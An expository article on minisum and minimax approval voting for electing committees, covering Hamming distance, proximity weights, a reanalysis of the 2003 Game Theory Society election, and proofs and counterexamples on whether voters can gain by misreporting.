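# Minisum and Minimax Approval Voting: Strategyproofness and the Approximation of Committee Objectives

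## What are the minisum and minimax rules?

Minisum and minimax approval voting are two rules for electing a committee of fixed size. Under both, each voter marks any number of candidates without ranking them. Minisum elects the candidates with the most marks. Minimax elects the committee with the smallest distance from its least satisfied voter, even if a popular candidate loses a seat as a result. Comparing the two rules is part of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, and of mechanism design, the study of which rules still work when participants may misstate what they want.

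Scientific societies often use approval ballots. Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* that the American Mathematical Society and the Game Theory Society both elect their councils this way. Almost all such elections use minisum. In *A minimax procedure for electing committees*, Brams, Kilgour and Sanver (2007) proposed minimax as an alternative that leaves no voter very far from the result. Their version gives some ballots more weight than others. This section defines the plain version, in which every voter counts equally.

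### Ballots, committees and distance

Let n be the number of voters, m the number of candidates and k the number of seats. Voter i's approval ballot P_i is the set of candidates she approves. It can contain any number of candidates, from none to all m, regardless of k. If the candidates are listed in a fixed order, a ballot can also be written as a string of m digits, with a 1 for each candidate the voter approves and a 0 for each other candidate. With candidates a, b, c, d and e, the ballot {a, b, e} is the string 11001.

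A committee K is a set of candidates too, so it has a string of its own, with exactly k ones. This is what makes the whole approach possible: ballots and committees are the same kind of object, and one can count the places where they differ. That count is the Hamming distance. It has two parts, the candidates the voter approves who lose and the candidates she does not approve who win:

d(P, K) = |P \ K| + |K \ P|

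The bars stand for the number of members in a set, and P \ K for the members of P outside K. Now |P \ K| is |P| minus the overlap |P ∩ K|, and |K \ P| is |K| minus the same overlap. Adding the two, and writing k for the size of the committee, gives the identity on which most later results rest:

d(P, K) = |P| + k − 2|P ∩ K|

For a single voter and a fixed number of seats, |P| and k are constant, so her distance from a committee depends only on how many of her approved candidates are on it. Each additional one lowers the distance by exactly 2. Ranking committees by closeness to her ballot therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how many of her approved candidates win. Recent work on committee elections often uses this number instead of the distance. For example, *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2026) defines a voter's utility as the number of her approved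 candidates who win.

The equivalence does not carry over to comparisons between voters. Suppose k = 2 and two voters each see one approved candidate elected. If one voter approved two candidates and the other approved four, their Hamming distances from the committee are 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 and 4 + 2 − 2 = 4. Lackner and Skowron (2022) explain in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* that minimax treats a ballot as an exact description of the committee the voter wants, so any larger or smaller set is worse. The smallest distance a voter can reach is therefore the difference between |P| and k, which is zero only if her ballot names exactly k candidates.

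Throughout this literature, researchers assume that a voter's preferences over outcomes depend on the Hamming distance between each outcome and her ballot. Brams and his coauthors assume that the ballot is the voter's favourite outcome and that she strictly prefers any nearer outcome to any farther one. They assume nothing about how she ranks outcomes at equal distances. When Amanatidis, Barrot and colleagues (2015) call minimax fair to the worst-off voter in *Multiple Referenda and Multiwinner Elections Using Hamming Distances*, they need the stronger assumption that utility falls linearly with distance. Comparing one voter's distance with another's makes little sense without some such assumption.

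The assumption fails for anyone who cares about combinations of candidates, because an approval ballot can't express a preference such as "two women and two men". Brams and colleagues give the example of a voter who wants a balanced committee of four from a list of four women followed by four men. Her two favourite committees might be 11001100 and 00110011. These differ in all eight places, so whichever she submits as her ballot, the other counts as the worst possible result for her.

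### The two rules

The minisum rule elects a size-k committee K that minimizes the total distance to the ballots, Σ_i d(P_i, K). The minimax rule elects a size-k committee K that minimizes the largest distance to any ballot, max_i d(P_i, K). Under minisum, a greater distance for one voter can be offset by smaller distances for others, whereas under minimax, smaller distances for others make no difference unless the largest distance also falls.

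Minisum looks from this definition as though it requires a search through all possible committees. It does not, because the total splits up candidate by candidate. Write s(c) for the number of voters who approve candidate c. If c wins, the voters who disagree with the committee about c are those who did not approve her, and there are n − s(c) of them. If c loses, the ones who disagree are her s(c) supporters. Every unit of distance is a disagreement between one voter and the committee about one candidate, so the total is

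Σ_i d(P_i, K) = Σ_{c in K} (n − s(c)) + Σ_{c not in K} s(c)

Collecting terms turns the right-hand side into

Σ_{all c} s(c) + kn − 2 Σ_{c in K} s(c)

The first sum is the number of approvals cast in the whole election, and kn is a constant, so neither depends on who wins. The total is therefore smallest when the winners' combined approvals are largest, which makes minisum the familiar rule of electing the k most-approved candidates. Replacing a winner with a loser who has one approval fewer adds 2 to the total.

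If the committee may have any size, each candidate can be decided separately. Electing c adds n − s(c) to the total distance, and leaving her out adds s(c), so minisum elects her if more than half the voters approve her and leaves her out if fewer than half do. At exactly half, either choice is optimal. If the size is fixed at k and fewer than k candidates have majority approval, the next most popular candidates fill the remaining seats. If more than k have it, the least popular of them are left out.

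A statistical argument also leads to the same answer. *Learning Real-Life Approval Elections* (2026) treats ballots as noisy copies of one central ballot U. A ballot's probability is multiplied by φ, a number between 0 and 1, for each candidate on which it differs from U. Multiplying these probabilities over all voters gives the observed election a probability proportional to φ raised to the sum of the ballots' distances from U. The most likely U is therefore the one with the smallest sum, which is the set of candidates approved by at least half the voters. This supports minisum when voters are all guessing at one right answer, but less strongly when they disagree because they want different things.

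Minimax cannot be decomposed this way. It depends on the voter farthest from the committee, and that voter can change with any swap of candidates. Whether electing c helps depends on who else is on the committee, so the candidates' scores alone do not determine the outcome.

### One election under both rules

Caragiannis, Kalaitzis and Markakis, in *Approximation Algorithms and Mechanism Design for Minimax Approval Voting*, illustrate the difference with four voters, five candidates and two seats. The ballots are:

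- Voter 1: {a, b, e}, or 11001
- Voter 2: {a, b}, or 11000
- Voter 3: {a, b, c, d}, or 11110
- Voter 4: {c, d, e}, or 00111

Candidates a and b have three approvals each, and c, d and e have two each, so minisum elects {a, b}. Voter 1 approves three candidates, including both winners, so her distance is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. Voter 2 approves exactly the two winners, so her distance is 0. Voter 3's distance is 2. Voter 4 approves three candidates but neither winner, so his distance is 3 + 2 − 0 = 5. This is the maximum possible distance, since he and the committee disagree about all five candidates.

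There are only ten possible committees, so the identity gives the complete picture:

| Committee | Distances of voters 1, 2, 3, 4 | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 1, 0, 2, 5 | 8 | 5 |
| {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {b, d} | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 10 | 3 |
| {a, e}, {b, e} | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 10 | 4 |
| {c, e}, {d, e} | 3, 4, 4, 1 | 12 | 4 |
| {c, d} | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 12 | 5 |

Minimax elects {a, c} or one of the three committees tied with it. If {a, c} replaces {a, b}, voters 1 and 2 each lose one approved winner, voter 3 still has two, and voter 4 goes from none to one. The sum rises from 8 to 10, while the maximum falls from 5 to 3.

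Parity also shows, without the table, that 3 is the best possible maximum. In the identity, the term 2|P ∩ K| is always even, so a voter's distance from any committee has the same parity as |P| + k. Voters 1 and 4 each approve three candidates and k = 2, so their distances can only be 1, 3 or 5. A maximum below 3 would require both voters to be at distance 1, with both winners on both ballots. This is impossible because {a, b, e} and {c, d, e} share only e.

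The committee {a, e} gives every voter at least one approved winner, just as {a, c} does, and it gives voter 1 two. Someone who wanted to maximise the smallest number of approved winners would therefore rate the two committees equally. Minimax rejects {a, e} because of voter 3, who has one approved winner, like voters 2 and 4, but submitted a longer ballot and so is at distance 4. Minimax is thus egalitarian about distance, which is not quite the same as being egalitarian about approved winners. Ballot lengths don't affect which committee minisum chooses, because they add the same constant to every committee's total.

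The four tied minimax committees all have the same sum, so minisum cannot choose between them. A usable rule needs a tie-breaking order, such as a fixed list of the committees. Minisum can tie too, but in this election it does so only if the size limit is removed, because exactly half the voters approve each of c, d and e, so adding any of them to {a, b} leaves the total at 8.

### Strategyproofness and the approximation ratio

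A rule can only respond to the ballots it receives, and voters may have reasons to send in false ones. A rule is strategyproof if no single voter can ever get a committee closer to her true ballot by reporting a different one. In symbols, let R(P_i, P_−i) be the committee that rule R elects when voter i reports P_i and everyone else reports P_−i. Then R is strategyproof if, for every election, every voter i and every false ballot P′_i,

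d(P_i, R(P_i, P_−i)) ≤ d(P_i, R(P′_i, P_−i))

Both sides measure distance from the true ballot P_i because the voter cares about that distance whatever she reports. The condition must hold for every possible set of other ballots, so even a voter who knows all of them can't gain by lying. With k fixed, distances change in steps of 2, so a successful lie always gives the liar at least one more winner she approves of. Minisum meets the condition with suitable tie-breaking, but minimax does not.

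Strategyproofness alone is easy to achieve. A rule that ignores the ballots and always elects {a, b} is strategyproof but useless. We also want to know how good an outcome a strategyproof rule can guarantee. To answer this, we need a measure of how far a rule falls short of the best committee.

The same measure is also useful for computational reasons. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. We can find a minisum committee in polynomial time by adding up approvals and sorting the candidates. LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta explain in *Some Results on Approximating the Minimax Solution in Approval Voting* that finding a minimax committee is NP-hard, so for large elections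 we may have to settle for a committee that is close to the best.

The approximation ratio says how close. For the minimax objective, let OPT be the largest distance to any ballot under the best possible size-k committee. A rule R has approximation ratio α if α is the smallest number such that, in every election,

max_i d(P_i, R(P)) ≤ α · OPT

where P is the full list of ballots. For the minisum objective the definition is the same, with the sum of distances in place of the maximum on both sides. A ratio of 1 means that the rule always finds an optimal committee, and a ratio of 2 means that its cost is never more than double the optimum. OPT is zero only when all voters approve the same k candidates, and in that case a rule with any finite ratio has to elect exactly those candidates.

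The ratio is a worst case over all elections, so a single election can only give a lower bound on it. In the example above, OPT is 3 and minisum's committee has a maximum distance of 5, so minisum's ratio for the minimax objective is at least 5/3. The minimax committees have a sum of distances of 10, while the smallest possible sum is 8, so minimax's ratio for the minisum objective is at least 5/4.

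## Why did Brams, Kilgour and Sanver propose minimax, and what did it change in a real election?

The political scientist Steven Brams, the mathematician Marc Kilgour and the economist Remzi Sanver first published minimax in 2004 as a way of settling treaties. Their chapter, *A Minimax Procedure for Negotiating Multilateral Treaties*, appeared in a volume honouring the political scientist Hannu Nurmi and again in a 2007 collection. A treaty that covers several disputed issues has the same form as a committee. Each government wants a yes or a no on each issue, so both its position and the final text can be written as strings of 0s and 1s. One of their cases was the 1954 negotiation of an oil-pollution treaty among 32 countries, where a simplified version of minimax would have led to a different outcome.

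Kilgour, Brams and Sanver (2006), in *How to Elect a Representative Committee Using Approval Balloting*, then compared several ways of choosing a committee from approval ballots and focused on weights that reduce the influence of voters with extreme views. The 2007 paper in *Public Choice* adopted one such scheme, proximity weights. The name "minimax" therefore covers both an unweighted and a weighted rule. LeGrand and colleagues credit the unweighted rule to the 2004 chapter and the weighted one to the later work. They study the unweighted rule, as does most later theory.

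### The case for the worst-off voter

Minisum can leave a few voters very far from the committee, and it lets a majority that votes as a bloc dictate the result. A majority can't do this under minimax, which LeGrand and colleagues count as an advantage. Brams and colleagues appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) judges social arrangements by how well they treat the people who do worst under them. In an election, the voter farthest from the committee does worst. Brams and colleagues recommend minimax to universities and other organisations that rely on committees, and suggest that it could help countries split into factions, such as Afghanistan and Iraq, to choose councils and cabinets that reflect the diversity of the electorate.

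Brams, Kilgour and Sanver don't claim this argument is always decisive. If the unhappy voters are only an isolated minority, they write, it may be better to represent the large majority well than to appease the few. In their view, whether to use minimax depends on how much importance one attaches to Rawls's criterion.

Fallback bargaining, a model of negotiation that Brams and Kilgour introduced in 2001, also leads to the same rule. Each participant starts by accepting only her favourite outcome. If they have no outcome in common, everyone also accepts her next-best outcomes, and so on until some outcome is acceptable to all.

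For committees, the process can be pictured on a cube. With three candidates, the eight possible committees are the corners, and an edge joins any two committees that differ by one candidate. With m candidates, the cube has m dimensions. The Hamming distance between a ballot and a committee is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. Each voter starts at the corner that matches her ballot, and at time t she accepts every committee within distance t. Everyone therefore accepts a committee at time t exactly when its largest distance to any ballot is at most t, so the first committee that all voters accept is the minimax committee. If the committee must have k members, only the corners that represent k-member committees count as possible agreements.

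This picture shows how much power plain minimax gives each voter. The process continues until the last voter agrees, whether there are four voters or four thousand. A thousand people who cast the same ballot have exactly as much influence as one person who casts it alone. Proximity weights are a response to this.

### How proximity weights work

Suppose the voters cast t distinct ballots q_1, …, q_t, and let m_j be the number of voters who cast q_j. The proximity weight of ballot q_j is

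w_j = m_j / Σ_h m_h d(q_j, q_h)

The denominator is the total distance from q_j to all the ballots in the election. A ballot gets a large weight if many people cast it or if it lies close to what others cast. The weighted rule then elects the committee K that minimizes max_j w_j d(q_j, K). In the hypercube picture, voters now travel at different speeds. A voter whose ballot has weight w moves at speed 1/w and reaches a committee at distance d at time wd. Voters with heavy ballots move slowly, so the agreement tends to form near them. (The conclusion of the 2007 paper describes the speeds as proportional to the weights, but this is a slip: they are inversely proportional, as an earlier passage of the paper correctly has it.)

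Brams and colleagues illustrate the rule with four voters, three candidates and no limit on committee size. One voter casts 100, one casts 110 and two cast 101. Ballot 100 differs from 110 in one place and from 101 in one place, and 110 differs from 101 in two. The weights are therefore:

- Ballot 100: 1 / (1·0 + 1·1 + 2·1) = 1/3
- Ballot 110: 1 / (1·1 + 1·0 + 2·2) = 1/5
- Ballot 101: 2 / (1·1 + 1·2 + 2·0) = 2/3

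Only the relative sizes matter, so we can multiply by 15 and use 5, 3 and 10. The table gives the distances from ballots 100, 110 and 101, in that order, before and after weighting.

| Committee | Plain distances | Largest | Weighted distances | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 5, 6, 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 3, 10 | 10 |
| 010 | 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 10, 3, 30 | 30 |
| 001 | 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 10, 9, 10 | 10 |
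| 110 | 1, 0, 2 | 2 | 5, 0, 20 | 20 |
| 101 | 1, 2, 0 | 2 | 5, 6, 0 | 6 |
| 011 | 3, 2, 2 | 3 | 15, 6, 20 | 20 |
| 111 | 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 10, 3, 10 | 10 |

The weighted rule elects 101. The two voters who cast 101 are there from the start, the 100 voter arrives at time 5, and the 110 voter arrives at time 6. Plain minimax elects 100 instead, because no voter's ballot differs from it on more than one candidate. The weights alone determine whether the third candidate wins a seat. Minisum ties the two committees, since exactly half the voters approve the third candidate.

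Brams and colleagues also consider multiplying each distance by the count m_j alone, which produces a three-way tie between 100, 101 and 111 in this election. They prefer proximity weights because the count does not reflect that the 100 voter is closer than the 110 voter to the two voters at 101.

A larger example shows how strongly the formula favours big groups. Suppose 60 voters cast one ballot, 40 cast another, and the two ballots differ on 13 candidates. The weights are 60/(40·13) and 40/(60·13), a ratio of 9 to 4, which is the square of the ratio of the group sizes. If the committee can have any size, the weighted rule elects one at distance 4 from the majority's ballot and 9 from the minority's, which makes the weighted distances equal (9·4 = 4·9). Plain minimax makes the unweighted distances as equal as possible, at 6 and 7. Minisum elects the majority's ballot, at distances 0 and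 13. The weighted rule is thus a compromise between the other two. It departs somewhat from Rawls, because the weight given to a badly served voter depends on how many others vote similarly.

The weight is also undefined when all voters cast the same ballot, because every distance in the denominator is then zero. A complete definition of the weighted rule therefore needs a special case, while plain minimax does not. The case is easy to add, since any sensible rule would elect the unanimous ballot, or the nearest committee of the required size.

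### Elections in which the two rules choose opposite committees

The 2007 paper's main theoretical results show how far apart the minisum and minimax winners can be. Brams and colleagues call two committees antipodes if they disagree about every candidate, as 1100 and 0011 do. They prove that with four candidates, a unique minisum winner can be the antipode of one of several tied minimax winners, and that with five, it can be the antipode of a unique minimax winner.

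Their five-candidate election has 11 voters and no limit on committee size. Ten of the voters each approve a different one of the ten possible sets of three candidates, and the eleventh approves nobody. Each candidate appears in six of the ten sets, so six of the 11 voters approve her, and minisum elects all five.

Minimax elects nobody. Each three-name ballot has a total distance of 27 to the other ballots, and the empty ballot has a total distance of 30, so their weights are in the ratio 10 to 9. The empty committee is at distance 3 from each of the ten three-name ballots, which gives a largest weighted distance of 30. (The published proof has 27 here, an arithmetic error that does not affect the conclusion.) The next-best committees have four members and a largest weighted distance of 36. The empty committee also wins under unweighted minimax, with a largest distance of 3, while every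 other committee is at distance 4 or more from at least one ballot.

The minisum committee is at distance 2 from each of the ten voters and at distance 5, the worst possible, from the eleventh. The minimax committee is at distance 3 from each of the ten and at distance 0 from the eleventh. Minimax makes ten people slightly worse off to spare one person a complete defeat, and the sum of distances rises from 25 to 30. To Brams and colleagues, the minimax outcome seems to represent all the voters better, but they concede in this same example that the majority might deserve priority.

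Electing everybody or nobody is unrealistic, but the same structure can arise with ordinary committees. Distances don't change if we reverse every voter's answer about certain candidates and also reverse whether each committee includes them. Doing this for two candidates turns the paper's four-candidate example into an election for two seats. Three voters approve {a, b}, and two voters each approve {a, c, d}, {b, c, d}, {c} and {d}. Candidates c and d have six approvals each and a and b have five, so minisum elects {c, d}. The three {a, b} voters get neither of their candidates and are at distance 4, while everyone else is at distance 1. The other five committees include {a, b}, the exact opposite of minisum's choice. All five have a largest distance of 3 and tie under minimax, with or without proximity weights.

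Klamler and Eckert (2008), in *Antipodality in committee selection*, showed that with any number of candidates above two, minisum and minimax can each have a unique winner and the two winners can be exact opposites. With three candidates and the plain minimax rule, 13 voters are enough. One voter casts each of 000, 100, 010 and 001, and three voters cast each of 110, 101 and 011. Seven of the 13 voters approve each candidate, so minisum elects 111. Every committee except 000 is the exact opposite of some voter's ballot and so has a largest distance of 3. Nobody cast 111, so the largest distance of 000 is only 2, and minimax elects only 000. In *An equity-efficiency trade-off in a geometric approach to committee selection* (2010), Eckert and Klamler treat opposite outcomes as the greatest possible conflict between fairness to the worst-off and total satisfaction, and propose minimizing a mixture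 of the two objectives.

These existence results show that the rules can disagree completely, but not how often they do, and the examples rely on carefully balanced ballots. Brams and colleagues suggest using computer simulation to find out how much the two outcomes differ on average.

The disagreement is perhaps most surprising when there is only one seat. Suppose four voters cast {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, c, d}. Candidate a has three approvals and the others have two each, so minisum elects a. This leaves the fourth voter at distance 4, because he approves all three losers and not a. If b wins, the distances are 1, 3, 3 and 2, so the largest is only 3, and the same is true for c and d. Minimax therefore elects b, c or d, each approved by only half the voters, over a candidate approved by a majority. With proximity weights the result is the same by a narrow margin, 27 against 28. Brams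 and colleagues admit that this "may seem bizarre", but hold that the most-approved candidate should not automatically win even a single-seat election.

### Ties and Pareto efficiency

A committee is Pareto-efficient if no other committee of the same size is closer to some voter and no farther from any other voter. Brams and colleagues note that minisum always elects an efficient committee. If another committee were closer to one voter and no farther from the rest, its sum of distances would be smaller, and minisum would have elected it instead.

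That proof does not work for minimax, because helping a voter who is not the farthest away does not change the maximum distance. If one voter in a single-seat election approves only a and another approves a, b, c and d, the second voter is at distance 3 whoever wins. All four candidates therefore tie under plain minimax, even though both voters approve a and only the second approves b, c and d.

Proximity weights don't remove the problem. In the four-voter election above, suppose that exactly one candidate must win. Committees 100 and 001 both have a largest weighted distance of 10, so they tie. Yet all four voters approve the first candidate and only two approve the third, and 100 is closer than 001 to two of the voters and equally close to the other two. (The illustration that Brams and colleagues give for this point does not work, since the committees they compare are equally far from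 every voter.)

A minimax winner can be inefficient only if it is tied with another committee. If some committee were better for one voter and no worse for the others, its maximum distance would be no higher, so it would be a minimax winner too. A unique minimax winner is therefore always efficient, and so is the tied committee with the smallest sum of distances. This is one argument for using minisum to break minimax ties, though Brams and colleagues leave open whether it is the appropriate way to do so.

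### The Game Theory Society election

In 2003 the Game Theory Society used approval voting for the first time, to fill 12 places on its 36-member council. There were 24 candidates, and 161 members (45 percent) voted. They approved 9.8 candidates on average. The most common choice was to approve 12, the number of seats, which 25 voters did. One voter approved all 24. Candidates received between 31 and 110 approvals. The society used minisum, and a candidate needed 69 approvals to win.

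Brams and colleagues obtained the ballots and calculated which candidates proximity-weighted minimax would have elected, for a council of 12 and for a council of any size. The table numbers the candidates from 1 (most approved) to 24 (least approved).

| Council size | Minisum | Proximity-weighted minimax |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seats | 1–12 | 1–6, 8, 9, 13, 14, 15, 24 |
| No limit | 1–5 | 1–4, 9, 11, 13, 15 |

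With 12 seats, minimax would have replaced the winners who came seventh, tenth, eleventh and twelfth with the candidates who came thirteenth, fourteenth, fifteenth and last. Brams and colleagues explain that leaving out the last-placed candidate would have put some voters at a greater weighted distance from the council.

In the published totals, each of the four displaced candidates had at least 69 approvals, three of the replacements had at most 69, and the fourth had 31. This exchange therefore leaves the minimax council with at least 38 fewer approvals in total. Each lost approval adds 2 to the sum of distances, so the sum rises by at least 76, or about half a disagreement per voter.

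Without a size limit, minisum elects only the five candidates with majority support. Minimax elects eight, but drops the fifth-placed candidate despite her majority. The candidate who came eleventh wins a seat on this eight-member minimax council but not on the 12-member one. Brams and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that a larger minimax committee need not contain a smaller one, and this is an example. With fixed sizes and consistent tie-breaking, a larger minisum committee always contains the smaller one, because each added seat goes to the next most popular candidate.

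So the two rules can give noticeably different results on real ballots. It is less clear whether the minimax council would have been more representative. In the abstract of their December 2006 preprint, Brams and colleagues wrote that minimax "may produce" a committee that better represents all voters. They made a stronger claim in the published abstract, writing that minimax "arguably would have produced" a more representative committee in this election. The paper lists the winners under each rule but gives no distances for either council, so readers can't check how much the farthest voter would have gained.

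Using the same ballots and the unweighted minimax rule, LeGrand and colleagues found that the largest distance between any ballot and the minisum council, made up of the 12 most-approved candidates, is 1.2143 times the smallest possible. Distances here are whole numbers no greater than 24, so the two distances must be 17 and 14. The minisum council therefore disagreed with at least one voter about 17 of the 24 candidates, while the unweighted minimax council would have reduced the largest disagreement to 14. This is an improvement for the worst-off voter, but the unweighted council may differ from the weighted one in the table.

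Minimizing the largest distance to any voter is only one meaning of "representative", and plain minimax does it by definition. When Brams and Kilgour later presented a different rule in *Satisfaction Approval Voting*, they defined representativeness as the number of voters who approve at least one winner. A council can do well on one measure but not the other. With 12 seats, a voter who approves two candidates, neither of whom is elected, is at distance 2 + 12 = 14, and a voter who approves only one losing candidate is at distance 13. Five members of the society approved only one or two candidates, so a council could meet the optimum of 14 without including anyone those five supported. A voter who approved 12 candidates would need at least five of them on the council to be within distance 14. Brams and Kilgour add that minimax, though well suited to electing representative individuals, does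 not guarantee parties seats in proportion to their support.

The ballots come from an election held under minisum. Members might have voted differently under minimax, where voters can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot, as Brams and colleagues prove. The reanalysis can only show the result of applying another rule to the same ballots, and it covers a single election in a society of specialists.

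Brams and colleagues also recalculated the results without the voter who approved all 24 candidates, and no council changed. They take this as a sign that a single outlier is unlikely to matter in an election with 100 or more voters. For the 12-seat council, this test is weaker than it looks, because that voter disagrees with any 12-member council about the 12 losers and so is always at distance 12. Under the plain rule, where the optimum is 14, removing him could not have changed the result. Under the weighted rule, he could affect the choice between councils only by slightly altering other voters' weights. An outlier who approved only a few candidates, all of them unpopular, would have been a better test.

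## Can a single voter gain by misreporting?

Under minisum, a voter can never get a committee closer to her true ballot by lying, provided ties are broken by a fixed order of the candidates. Under minimax she sometimes can, whatever the tie-breaking order. Both results assume she judges committees by Hamming distance. With a fixed number of seats, the minisum result fails for a voter who likes some of her approved candidates more than others.

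### Minisum without a size limit

Brams and colleagues prove that minisum is strategyproof by looking at one candidate at a time, since a majority vote decides each candidate separately when the committee has no size limit. Suppose a voter approves of candidate c but leaves her off the ballot. Then c loses one approval and gains one disapproval, which can turn a win into a tie or a loss, or a tie into a loss, but can never help her. The omission doesn't affect any other candidate. By the same reasoning, approving a candidate the voter does not want can only help that candidate.

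Each false entry on a voter's ballot affects one candidate and can only push that candidate's result away from what she wants, so no combination of false entries brings the committee closer to her true ballot. (The paper's table of cases contains a slip. It treats a withdrawn approval as narrowing the gap between approvals and disapprovals by one, when it narrows it by two. The conclusion still holds.)

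Brams and colleagues state the result without mentioning committee size, but this proof works only when there is no size limit. It assumes that a vote on one candidate cannot affect the others, which is false when the committee has k seats, because a candidate who gains a seat takes it from someone else.

### Minisum with k seats

Caragiannis and colleagues state that minisum is also strategyproof with k seats if a fixed priority order of the candidates settles ties. They omit the proof, which is short. Minisum ranks the candidates by number of approvals, breaks ties by the priority order, and elects the first k. Suppose a voter with true ballot P changes her reported ballot one candidate at a time.

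- **She drops a candidate c whom she approves.** Candidate c may move down the list, while the others keep their order relative to one another. The committee changes only if c falls out of the first k places, and then the candidate who was in place k + 1 takes the seat. The voter loses one approved winner and gains at most one.
- **She adds a candidate c whom she does not approve.** Candidate c may move up the list. The committee changes only if c enters the first k places, and then she replaces the candidate who was in place k. The voter gains no approved winner and may lose one.

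In both cases at most one winner changes, and the number of winners in P never rises. The voter can turn P into any false ballot P′ by first dropping the candidates in P but not in P′, then adding those in P′ but not in P. No step raises the number of winners she truly approves, so the whole sequence can't either. Since k is fixed, the lie never brings the committee closer to P.

In the earlier election with ballots {a, b, e}, {a, b}, {a, b, c, d} and {c, d, e}, minisum leaves the fourth voter at the maximum distance of 5. Even so, he cannot gain by misreporting, because he already gives c, d and e all the support he can and gives a and b none.

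### Why the tie-breaking order matters

The proof depends on the order of the other candidates staying the same when one voter changes her ballot. If the rule can break ties differently in different elections, minisum is not strategyproof. Caragiannis and colleagues show this with three voters, two seats and the ballots {a, b}, {b, c} and {b}. Candidate b has three approvals, and a and c have one each, so {a, b} and {b, c} tie. Suppose the rule elects {a, b}. If the second voter reports {c} instead of {b, c}, b drops to two approvals and the same two committees tie again. If the rule now picks {b, c}, she gains by lying. A fixed priority order prevents this because it ranks a and c the same way in both elections.

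Breaking ties by a fixed ranking of whole committees does not prevent gains from misreporting either. Lackner and Skowron (2018), in *Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules and Strategic Voting*, give an example with three seats and the two ballots {a, b} and {c, d}. Ties go to {a, b, e} if it is among the tied committees, and otherwise to {a, c, d}. Candidates a, b, c and d have one approval each and e has none, so {a, c, d} wins and the first voter gets one candidate she approves of. If she reports {a, b, e} instead, all five candidates have one approval, {a, b, e} wins, and she gets two. No ranking of individual candidates could produce both results, because the first requires b to rank below a, c and d, and the second requires b to rank in the top three.

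A voter cannot gain by misreporting if a fair lottery decides between tied committees. Some candidates are certain of a seat, and a random draw among the tied candidates fills the remaining seats. Lackner and Skowron prove that no lie raises a voter's chance of getting at least any given number of approved winners. Their proof also goes through the ballot one change at a time. Dropping an approved candidate can move her from a certain seat into the draw, or out of the draw. Adding an unwanted candidate can move her into the draw, or from the draw to a certain seat. None of these changes improves the voter's chances.

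They also show that minisum is the only non-trivial rule with this property among rules that score a committee by adding up one number per voter. Each voter's number depends on how many of the committee's members she approves and how many candidates she approves in total. Minimax is not one of these rules because it takes a maximum instead of a sum.

### How a voter can manipulate minimax

The same three ballots, {a, b}, {b, c} and {b}, show why no tie-breaking order can make minimax strategyproof. The table lists the distances of voters 1, 2 and 3 from each possible committee, first with true ballots and then with voter 2 reporting {c}.

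| Committee | True ballots | Largest | Voter 2 reports {c} | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0, 2, 1 | 2 | 0, 3, 1 | 3 |
| {b, c} | 2, 0, 1 | 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 2 |
| {a, c} | 2, 2, 3 | 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 3 |

With true ballots, {a, b} and {b, c} tie. If the rule elects {a, b}, voter 2 can report {c}, which makes her ideal committee, {b, c}, the only minimax committee. If the rule elects {b, c}, voter 1 can get {a, b} in the same way by reporting {a}. One of the two can therefore gain by lying under any tie-breaking order, because the lie produces a unique winner. Breaking the tie by lottery doesn't prevent this either, because lying turns the voter's even chance of getting the ideal committee into certainty.

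The lie works because it changes whose distance sets the maximum. When voter 2 drops b, her reported distance from every committee that contains b goes up by 1, from 2 to 3 for {a, b} and from 0 to 1 for {b, c}. This doesn't affect how minisum ranks the two committees, because both totals rise from 3 to 4. Under minimax, the extra 1 on {b, c} has no effect, since voter 1 is farther from that committee. But the extra 1 on {a, b}, the committee voter 2 likes less, makes her the farthest voter from it and rules it out.

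A voter can get the same effect by adding candidates. LeGrand and colleagues use an election with two seats and the ballots {c, d}, {d, e}, {c, d, e}, {e}, {a, c, d, e} and {b, c, d, e}. The minimax committees are {d, e} and {c, e}, each with a largest distance of 2, and both are at distance 2 from the first voter. If she reports {a, b, c, d} instead, her reported distance from each rises to 4, and her favourite committee, {c, d}, wins outright with a largest distance of 3. The distance for the voter who approves only e rises from 1 to 3, so the new committee is worse by the minimax standard.

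LeGrand and colleagues draw a general strategy from this example. If most voters disapprove of certain candidates, a voter may be able to approve those candidates safely and so force the committee to match her preferences on the candidates who are in dispute.

Brams and colleagues prove that their proximity-weighted version is also open to manipulation. In their four-voter election, with ballots 100, 110, 101 and 101 and no size limit, the rule elects 101, which is at distance 2 from the ballot of the voter who approves 110. If she reports 100 instead, there are two ballots for 100 and two for 101, the weights become equal, and the two outcomes tie. She prefers 100, which is at distance 1 from her true ballot, so she gains as long as ties don't always go to 101.

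The three-ballot example above closes this gap because it also works for the weighted rule. When all voters report truthfully, {a, b} and {b, c} tie, each with a largest weighted distance of 2/3. If voter 2 reports {c} instead, her ballot moves further from the others, so her weight falls from 1/3 to 1/5. Even with this lower weight, her weighted distance from {a, b} is 3/5, while the largest weighted distance for {b, c} is 1/2, so {b, c} wins alone.

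### Is manipulation feasible in practice?

Brams and colleagues argue that minimax is probably almost as resistant to manipulation in practice as minisum. They reason that a manipulator would need nearly complete information about how others intend to vote and would then face a very hard computation.

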